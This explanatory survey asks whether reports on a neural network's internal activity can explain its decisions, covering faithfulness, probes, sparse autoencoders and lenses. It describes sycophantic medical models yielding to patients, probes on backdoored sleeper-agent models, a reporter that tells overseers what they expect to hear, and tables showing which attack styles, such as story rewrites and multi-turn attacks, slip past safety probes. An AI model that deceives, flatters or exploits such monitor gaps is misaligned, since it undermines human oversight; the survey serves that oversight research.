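# Self-monitoring modules: can a report of a neural network's internal activity explain its decisions?

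## What a self-monitoring module is and what its reports could be about

A self-monitoring module is a component that takes in the internal activity of a learning system and produces a report on it, in numbers or words. The learning system is usually an artificial neural network, the kind of program used in image classifiers and chatbots. The report goes to the people who build or supervise the network and, in some designs, back into the network. Researchers build these modules because a network's answers come without reasons. For example, a language model that outputs "acid reflux" has carried out billions of multiplications that don't appear in its answer.

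### The four parts

A self-monitoring module needs a place in the network to read from, a component that condenses the activity there, and a report. Some modules also have a path that returns the report to the system. The observed network is called the *target model*, and the component that turns its activity into a report is called the *reporter*. The reporter can be a separate network, a branch attached to the target, or the target itself.

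The experiments in *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* fit this definition on a small scale. A network classifies images or film reviews, and alongside its class probabilities it outputs a prediction of its own internal numbers at one chosen layer. That layer is the reading place, the network's output stage is the reporter, and the predicted numbers are the report. Nothing uses the report while the network runs. During training, though, an extra penalty that grows with the report's error changes the network's internals, which creates an indirect return path.

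A reporter that writes in words has to be larger. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which a second language model, the "verbalizer", receives a target model's activations along with a question and writes an answer in ordinary English. These methods lack the fourth part, and a person instead reads the answer and decides how to use it.

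A chatbot that answers "why did you say that?" is a borderline case. The target produces the report itself, and in a loose sense all its words come from its internal activity. But its explanation may not depend on the particular activity that produced the earlier answer, and ordinary chatbot training doesn't guarantee that it does.

### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers, carried out in steps called layers. Each layer combines the list from the previous layer with stored numbers called weights and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts a trained network to a narrower task.

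An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. A module that reports on a particular answer has to read activations because they change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same.

Language models first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this stream, computes an update (partly from the streams of other tokens) and adds the update back in. If *h*₀ is the starting list for a token and *u*₁ is the first layer's update, then *h*₁ = *h*₀ + *u*₁, and after 32 layers

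*h*₃₂ = *h*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₃₂.

The starting list in this sum depends only on the token and stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation tends to contain a good deal of information about the input text as well as whatever the network has computed. A network also produces a great many activation numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Li and colleagues used, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each, or about 65 million for a case description of 500 tokens. A reporter discards nearly all of them, so a person or a training procedure has to determine what it keeps.

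### Three things a report can be true of

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li imagines a language model used for medical diagnosis that concludes a patient has acid reflux. Suppose the patient reported chest tightness when climbing stairs that goes away with rest, mentioned some burning after meals, and added, "I'm sure it's just reflux." The tightness suggests a heart problem, but the model still outputs reflux. When the patient asks why, it cites the burning after meals.

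| The report is true of | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| (a) the input | "The patient describes burning after meals." | The text contains no such description. |
| (b) what the network represents | "The activations encode heart disease as a likely diagnosis." | The activations carry no such information. |
| (c) what caused the output | "The patient's own guess tipped the answer to reflux." | The answer is the same without the guess. |

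Report (a) can be true without any matching fact of type (b). The burning is in the text, but the layer that the reporter reads may not represent it. The reporter may also add information that it didn't get from that layer. In an example from Li and colleagues, the input mentions a person called Alice, and the question is which country she comes from. The verbalizer may get the country from the target's activations, or it may recover only the name and supply the country from its own training. The answer is *privileged* information only in the first case, meaning that the target's internals hold it and the target's inputs and outputs alone do not reveal it.

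Type (b) can also hold without (c). Suppose the activations encode both the burning after meals and heart disease. Both reports are then true of the network's internals, but neither explains why the model answered "reflux". If we delete the sentence about burning and run the model again, it still answers "reflux", but if we delete only the patient's guess, the answer changes to "angina", so the guess caused the original answer. The model's stated reason is true of the input and very possibly true of the internals, but wrong about the cause. Belinda Li gives an accurate self-report for such a case: "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer."

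The case is invented, but the behaviour is common. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed a wrong belief on medical models for three turns of conversation. The models switched to that belief 32.1% of the time when it was close to the correct diagnosis, and 23.2% of the time on average across all levels of closeness where a switch could be measured. With the close beliefs, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted the patient's diagnosis in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. When it changed to a different diagnosis from the patient's, perhaps because of the pressure itself, "the model agreed with the patient" would be a false report.

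*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a wrong medical answer "was caused by sycophancy". In the single-turn version, the judge decides this by checking whether the answer matches the user's false claim. This is a sensible way to count cases, but a match doesn't show that the claim caused the answer, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires running the model without the claim.

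### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the definitions that most later work follows. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. For example, the medical model's explanation about burning after meals is plausible but unfaithful, while an accurate printout of 4,096 numbers is faithful but convinces nobody.

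The word "faithful" has since broadened in meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg apply it to the reasoning process, which is closest to (c). Li and colleagues apply it to descriptions of activations that are true of what the target represents, which is (b). Both uses are reasonable, but a reporter can be faithful in sense (b) and still not help explain a decision. So when someone calls a method's reports faithful, it helps to ask whether they mean faithful to the network's state or to the cause of its output.

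Why is a fluent explanation no evidence of faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems with an added text generator that learns to explain the model's decisions from explanations written by people. Training pushes the generator towards text like theirs, and the people were giving reasons for an answer, with no view of the network's internals. The generator's text will therefore be about equally smooth whichever way the network reached its decision. In terms of probability, fluency should shift one's opinion only by the ratio

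P(fluent | faithful) / P(fluent | unfaithful),

and for a generator like this the ratio is close to 1. Much the same goes for language models that explain themselves, since they too learned from human text what a good reason sounds like.

The same problem affects the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that this text can set out a valid path to the answer and still omit factors that affected it. The medical model could list every symptom, weigh each one and diagnose reflux without mentioning the patient's guess.

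*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) complained that most evaluations of self-explanations tested plausibility, and that researchers had no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes a set of indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. Meanwhile, people act on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

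### People who explain their own behaviour

Psychologists had already found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

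On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people in this situation judge what would be a likely cause of such a choice instead of looking inward, and a stocking's weave seems a more likely cause than its position on a table. Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her, then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed at the same influences from one-line descriptions. The subjects were no more accurate than the observers. For ratings of intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of likeability, the subjects' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects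 but 0.89 with the observers' guesses.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Research on language models has adopted much the same standard, called *privileged access*. A model has privileged access if it can describe itself more accurately than another model with equal training and resources can describe it.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished the contents of the mind from its processes. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at the same time. Most solved it by swinging one cord as a pendulum, shortly after Maier had casually set a cord in motion. One of them, a psychology professor, said the idea came from an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that he had this image but denied that it was the process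 that solved the problem, so his report satisfies (b) but not (c).

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues found a starker version in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak. In the best-known test, which Gazzaniga describes in the Scientific American article *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the left hemisphere saw a chicken's foot and the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient picked out matching pictures, a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When the experimenters asked about the shovel, the patient replied that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", as Gazzaniga told MPR News in *The roots of consciousness* (2017). Another time, the experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to the right hemisphere alone. The patient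 stood and explained that he had needed to stretch. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, call this pure *confabulation*, since the speaking hemisphere had no access to the command. People who confabulate don't know the answer but give one anyway, without meaning to deceive.

Both bodies of work have limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some subjects may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 between the weight people said they gave to each feature of an option and the weight that best fitted their choices. Accuracy alone does not show that people have access to how they decide, because they could also infer it, and *Invisible Gorillas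 in the Mind* (2025) concedes that good inference is difficult to rule out completely. The split-brain findings rest on a handful of unusual patients. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that such patients can detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field and say where it is, so the speaking hemisphere may well have registered that something appeared without being able to identify it.

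The human studies show that a system can explain its own behaviour fluently, sincerely and wrongly, and their control, comparison with an outside observer, can be applied directly to neural networks. They also suggest which mistakes to expect. A language model has learned from a great deal of human explanation, so it has probably picked up the usual human theories of what causes what, including the theory that a diagnosis rests on symptoms. None of this shows that a model's self-reports are generally false, or that they go wrong by the same mechanism. Unlike a split-brain patient, a language model has not had its connections cut, and the activations behind its first answer can remain available while it writes the explanation. Models are also easier to experiment on. Nisbett and Wilson could not rearrange the stockings and have the same shopper choose again with no memory of the first visit,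 but anyone with a copy of the medical model can delete the patient's guess and run it again.

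## Early designs that attach an explanation component to a network

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the first deep networks to give written explanations. It named the species of bird in a photograph and added a reason, such as a "black cheek patch" for the Kentucky warbler. The paper distinguishes explanations of how a model works ("filter 2 has a high activation") from justifications, which describe how the picture fits the answer ("it has red eyes"). The researchers aimed only for justifications, because these may be more useful to people who don't know how such networks are built.

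### InterpNET

Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, tried to get sentences about the network's reasoning by giving the text generator the classifier's internal activity. A pretrained image network first turns the photograph into 8,192 numbers, and a small classifier turns those into probabilities for 200 species. With one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, the steps are

*f*₁ = the 8,192 picture features

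*f*₂ = relu(*W*₂*f*₁ + *b*₂)

*f*₃ = softmax(*W*₁*f*₂ + *b*₁)

Here the *W*s and *b*s are weights, relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. InterpNET joins the three lists end to end and passes them to an LSTM, a type of text-generating network common at the time, which writes a sentence word by word.

Barratt trained the classifier first, then trained the LSTM to reproduce sentences that people had written about the same photographs. The photographs came from a standard collection of 11,788 bird pictures with ten sentences each. The training signal for the sentences stopped at the classifier's activations, so training the LSTM could not alter the classifier.

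Three automatic scores measure how closely the generated sentences match the human ones. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr weights unusual phrases more heavily.

| What the generator received | METEOR | BLEU | CIDEr | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture features only (captioning) | 32.2 | 48.2 | 55.5 | 81.3% |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 | 55.6 | 68.3 | 81.3% |
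| All layers, one hidden | 36.1 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 81.5% |
| All layers, two hidden | 37.9 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 79% |
| All layers, three hidden | 31.7 | 47.3 | 54.3 | 76.7% |
| Earlier system of Hendricks and colleagues | 29.2 | n/a | 56.7 | n/a |

Barratt took the improvement over captioning as substantial evidence that the activations represent the classifier's reasoning. The result for the generator that received class probabilities and no picture makes this doubtful, because on all three scores it closed about half the gap between captioning and the best version. Barratt guessed that it had memorised the best sentence for each species. Hendricks and colleagues had seen something similar when they gave their generator a picture of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", and its sentence mentioned colours that weren't in the picture. The hidden layers may still add something, but showing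 that would require a version that received the picture features and the probabilities without a hidden layer, and Barratt's comparison didn't include one.

The human sentences also limit what a high score can mean. The researchers behind *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016) had asked workers to describe only the bird's appearance, to leave out the background, and not to name the species even if they knew it. Suppose a classifier recognises gulls by the sea behind them. The training sentences leave out the sea, so InterpNET would learn to write about white wings, and it could do so because the picture features are among the activations it reads. A classifier that really relied on the wings would come with exactly the same training sentences. What the generator learns to approximate is

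P(sentence a person would write | photograph),

and nothing in this expression depends on how the classifier works.

*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) reports that generators trained on human explanations clearly outperformed generators trained on descriptions, and recommends collecting explanations for this purpose. But these explanations still give people's reasons for the answer, not the network's. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) describes a partial remedy. The network that controls the car gives more weight to some regions of the camera image than to others, and training pushes the text generator to give more weight to the same regions. This ties the text to something the controller did, but the wording still comes from human explanations, and two different reasons for braking can lie in the same region.

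### A map of the network's activity

In *Coloring the Black Box* (2019), Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues thought that text explainers gave very little insight into the networks themselves. Their method, "self-introspection", uses no human sentences. One network they studied classifies handwritten digits and has 12 hidden layers of 200 units each, so each image produces 2,400 activations. An autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle, compresses these activations to two numbers, which place the image as a point on a flat map. Another small network uses the two numbers to estimate the size of the classifier's error on that image.

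The autoencoder learns by minimising the difference between the original activations *h* and the rebuilt ones *ĥ*, measured as ½‖*ĥ* − *h*‖², plus a term that keeps the points close together. The error estimator learns from the classifier's known errors.

Images of the same digit formed clusters on the map, and most mistakes fell between clusters. For example, a 4 misclassified as a 2 landed between the regions for 4 and 2. On average, the estimated error was 100 to 1,000 times higher for misclassified digits than for correctly classified ones. The estimates were worse for a second classifier, which sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 76.2% accuracy. Some cats landed among the dogs and vice versa, and the estimator gave them a low error. The estimator uses only the position on the map, so it can't detect a mistake that produces typical activity.

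This component's training target is the network's own activity, so training does not reward it for writing what a person would write. But its output is a point on a map, which does not explain why the network made a decision. *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* (2020) uses a similar compressed summary as an input to the module that picks a robot's next behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, developed years later, also check a summary by rebuilding the activity from it, but their summary is a passage of text.

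### Self-explaining AI and its warning light

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) wanted explanations in human terms, with evidence that they were related to the decision. Elton started from the premise that deep networks mostly interpolate between their training examples. If so, a few simple rules will misdescribe the networks, and the networks are likely to fail on inputs unlike their training examples.

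The main example is a pair of systems that judge whether a lung nodule is cancerous. One branch of the network outputs the diagnosis. Another outputs scores for visual attributes, such as how round or spiky the nodule is, and learns them from clinicians' ratings. The builders presented the attributes as an explanation of the diagnosis, since the branches share their early layers. Elton objected that they had given no evidence that the two outputs were related, and proposed a score for each attribute *A*:

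*R*(*A*) = Σᵢ MI(*L*ᵢ, *D*) × MI(*L*ᵢ, *A*)

*D* is the diagnosis and *L*ᵢ is the *i*-th activation in the last layer that the branches share. MI, or mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is high when the same activations are informative about both the attribute and the diagnosis. Elton also suggested training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If that model is less accurate than the network, the network must also be using information beyond the attributes.

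A high *R* doesn't establish that a feature caused the diagnosis, though a low one would cast doubt on the explanation. Suppose large nodules tend to be both spiky and cancerous, and the network diagnoses by size alone. An activation that encodes size is then informative about both spikiness and the diagnosis, so spikiness gets a high *R* even though the network didn't use it.

Elton's design also outputs separate confidence levels for the decision and the explanation. One way to estimate confidence with little computation is to run the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measure how much the output varies. The design also includes a "warning light" that comes on when an input lies outside the range of the training data. Elton gives the example of drawing the smallest region without dents or holes around all the training points, after compressing them if they have very many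 dimensions, and raising an alert for any point outside it. Such a region also covers empty gaps between groups of training examples, so an unfamiliar input that falls in a gap would not trigger the alert. Pardo and colleagues found most of their classifier's mistakes in such gaps.

Elton proposed these parts without building or testing them. Four years later, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) credited Elton with the self-explaining approach and repeated the requirement that explanations relate to the model's own reasoning, but added that nobody yet knew how to make self-explanations faithful. The requirement persists in Li's definition of introspection, which includes agreement between a model's self-explanations and its internal mechanisms and behaviour.

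### Introspective networks

*Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) uses a network's internals to classify an input a second time. Suppose an image classifier outputs "spoonbill". To explain, in effect, why the answer is not "flamingo", the method calculates how the weights would have to change to produce that answer. This list of changes is called a gradient. The method does the same for every class the network can output, using a shortcut that obtains all the gradients for the last layer in one pass. A small three-layer network, trained on the same labelled images as the original, takes these gradients as input and outputs a new classification.

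Prabhushankar and AlRegib report that the combined system is 4% more robust on noisy data and 42% less prone to calibration errors, which are mismatches between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The benchmark applied 19 kinds of distortion to small photographs. ResNet-18, a standard network, got 67.89% of the distorted photographs right by itself and 71.4% with the second stage. Accuracy improved most on blurred images. It improved little on images with altered brightness or contrast, probably because the last layer has lost such low-level detail. On clean photographs, the second stage barely changed accuracy (91.02% before, 90.93% after).

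So the gradients contain information that the first answer didn't fully use. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't make the gradients an explanation of that answer, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib call their features post-hoc, not causal. They also warn that the second stage would reinforce any bias in the first, because it receives all its information through that stage.

### A supervisory network and the question of training data

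The forum post *Thoughts on self-inspecting neural networks* (2023) proposes the most ambitious of the early designs, a supervisory network that monitors a language model during training. It would receive the model's inputs, activations and outputs, an evaluation of those outputs, and the resulting changes to the weights. At first it would learn to predict which weights a given example will change. Eventually it would answer questions such as "Where is the concept of X → Y stored?" and make edits on request.

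A commenter asked what data the supervisory network would be trained on. The author replied that it would be the model's inputs, outputs and weight changes, and hoped that the network would learn from these to label parts of the model in human terms. That data is enough to train a network to predict weight changes, but it doesn't include correct answers to questions about where a concept is stored, and nobody had a source of such answers.

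People could write the training answers for an explanation component, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could go wrong. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One network predicts what the security camera will show, and a reporter attached to it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers for cases they can judge with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would fit these answers equally well. A "direct translator" puts what the network represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. If a thief has tampered with the camera, for instance, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human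 simulator fits those answers better than the direct translator does.

InterpNET's generator resembles the human simulator in a limited way. *Neurons to Words* (Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger, 2025) used a similar design with a much larger text generator. The researchers took the 1,568 activations from the first layer of a small digit classifier, converted each to one of five letters indicating its strength, and fine-tuned language models to turn the letters into a list of shapes. Most of the training images were computer-generated, so the correct list was known exactly. The models reached 80% accuracy on new computer-generated images. But the labels describe the shapes in the image, and a first layer preserves much of the image, so a reporter can score well by recovering the input. One model, which had received only letters, was asked how many curves an image had and answered, "You can see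 this by looking at the shape of the ellipse".

Deliberately changing a model and recording the change provides a better source of answers. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made many fine-tuned models, each labelled with a description of what its fine-tuning did. They used these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a compatible fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. In two proof-of-concept tests, models accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge that fine-tuning had given them. Because the labels are facts about the model, guessing what a person would write about an input does not help, although a reporter trained on deliberate changes may do less well on unintended ones. The question-answering half of the forum proposal also reappeared in activation oracles, which are language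 models trained to answer questions about activations.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a way to monitor weight changes without training a special reporter. A script compares a model's weights before and after an update and writes a one-page summary of the tokens the change affects most. A language model then reviews the summary for signs of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The script runs no text through either version of the model, so its scores describe the change in the weights and are not probabilities of any output.

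## Reading internal activity with probes, dictionary features and lenses

Before anyone trained language models to describe activations, researchers read them mainly with probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which take less compute. A verbal reporter is worth the extra compute only if it can do something these methods can't.

### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to read one property from a target model's activations, while the target's own weights stay fixed. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

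*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The *h*s are the activation, and training sets the *w*s and *b*. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose we want to know whether the medical model's activations encode heart disease. We label a few thousand case descriptions by whether they point to heart disease, run the model on each, and save the activation at the last token. Training then adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has four, and the trained probe has weights (0.8, 0.5, −1.0, 0.6) and *b* = −1.5. For a new patient with activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0), the sum is

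(0.8 × 2.0) + (0.5 × −1.0) + (−1.0 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 3.0) − 1.5 = 0.9,

and σ(0.9) is about 0.71. Another patient's activation, (0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5), gives a sum of −1.3 and a probability of 0.21. Someone still has to choose the threshold at which a probability counts as a positive.

Labelled examples of rare misbehaviour are hard to get. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers built a probe without any examples of misbehaviour, using the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The probe separated the prompts that set off the misbehaviour from the others almost perfectly. The researchers attributed this to how prominently these models' activations encode the coming misbehaviour, and left open whether deception that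 arose naturally would be as easy to detect. For cases where a few real examples exist, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that adding many negative examples worked better on average than keeping the two classes balanced.

### Decodable and used

A probe's high accuracy shows that a property is decodable, meaning that the probe can predict it from the activations. This result calls for caution, partly because the probe may have learned the task itself from its training labels.

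In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang checked for this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probes read ELMo's activations and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammatical information in the activations doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

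| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

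*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorising and that simple probes can miss information that is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a rough check and doesn't measure how much information an activation holds.

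Researchers still use this check, adapting it to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a recovered answer. A probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning, so the researchers trained control probes with the labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

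Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's open problems that probes "detect correlations, rather than causal variables". In the four-number example, suppose the later layers multiply the fourth number by zero. That number contributes 1.8 to the probe's sum, so removing it would lower the probe's probability of heart disease from 0.71 to 0.29 but leave the network's diagnosis unchanged. This can easily happen in a transformer, because the residual stream can keep information that no later layer reads. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

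Even when a probe's labels come from a causal experiment, its accuracy doesn't show that it relies on the computation that produced the decision. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues ran models with and without a user's hint and recorded whether the hint had changed the answer. They then trained small adapters to predict this from the activations of the whole conversation in the run with the hint. These monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on four models. Other monitors received activations from a replay of the conversation with different wording, formatting or instructions. The original activations improved on the best of these substitutes by at most 0.014, so the monitors had little need for the particular computation in which the hint changed the answer. The original activations helped more on cases where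 rewording the input changed the correct label.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, someone has to choose a property first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns from the activations alone. Reading them one unit at a time doesn't work well, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE instead treats each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and learns the dictionary. It has two steps:

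*f* = relu(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

The input *h* might have 4,096 numbers. The code *f* might have 65,000, nearly all of them zero, and each non-zero entry is an active "feature". Every feature has its own direction *d*, a list of 4,096 numbers, and adding up the active directions in the right amounts gives the reconstruction *ĥ*. A common version of the training minimises

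‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activating many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Unlike the autoencoder of Pardo and colleagues, an SAE has a very wide middle layer, but it activates only a small part of that layer at a time. Training an SAE takes a lot of data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model.

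After training, the features are numbered but have no labels. To label feature 20,317, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common. For the patient with chest tightness, the labelled code might contain "chest pain on exertion" at 4.1, "burning after meals" at 2.7, "user offers an opinion" at 1.9, and a few dozen weaker features.

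The labels are the weakest part of the method. The texts that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of those that activate it weakly. A feature labelled "user offers an opinion" might instead respond to the word "sure". Even a correct label describes only what activates the feature, not what later layers do with it. The dictionary also reconstructs the activity imperfectly, and whatever it leaves out does not appear in the code.

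Probes can also take SAE features as input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports that these probes outperform probes on raw activations when little computing power is available while the model runs.

### The logit lens

A language model's last step turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an earlier layer:

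*p*ₗ = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ is the activation after layer *l*, norm is the model's usual rescaling before output, and *U* is the matrix that converts an activation into token scores. The method needs no training or labels. It might rank "angina" first when applied to the medical model after layer 20 of 32, while the model's output is "reflux". The method can work because an earlier activation is a partial sum of the final one.

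A middle layer doesn't have to store information in the form that the output step expects, though, and early layers often don't. The lens then returns irrelevant tokens even if the activation holds the information, so a meaningless result isn't evidence that the information is missing. The tuned lens addresses this by training a correction for each layer, and the newer Jacobian lens uses derivatives to account for the layers in between. The plain lens also gives only a ranking of single tokens. It could show "angina" but not "the patient's guess outweighed the symptoms", and seeing "angina" at layer 20 wouldn't establish that the final answer depended on it.

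### Probes as live monitors

AI companies now use probes to detect people who are trying to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. The main advantage of probes is that they add little computation, because the target model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the target model's size.

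Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe scores every exchange, token by token. The probe's scores are averaged over recent tokens so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm. If the score is high, a language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The threshold for escalation can be low because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check. The combination outperformed either part alone, probably because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes.

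Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1% and argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this depends heavily on the probe. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly on short inputs, then tested them on other kinds of input. Their preferred probe replaces the average over the whole input with the highest weighted average in any window of ten tokens.

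| Input | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless inputs | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
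| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreak techniques | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe misses nearly all attacks in long inputs because it averages its scores over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a short harmful request hardly changes the average. Changing how the probe combines its scores fixes most of this problem without long training examples, but does little to help it catch attacks rewritten as stories. The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either achieved alone.

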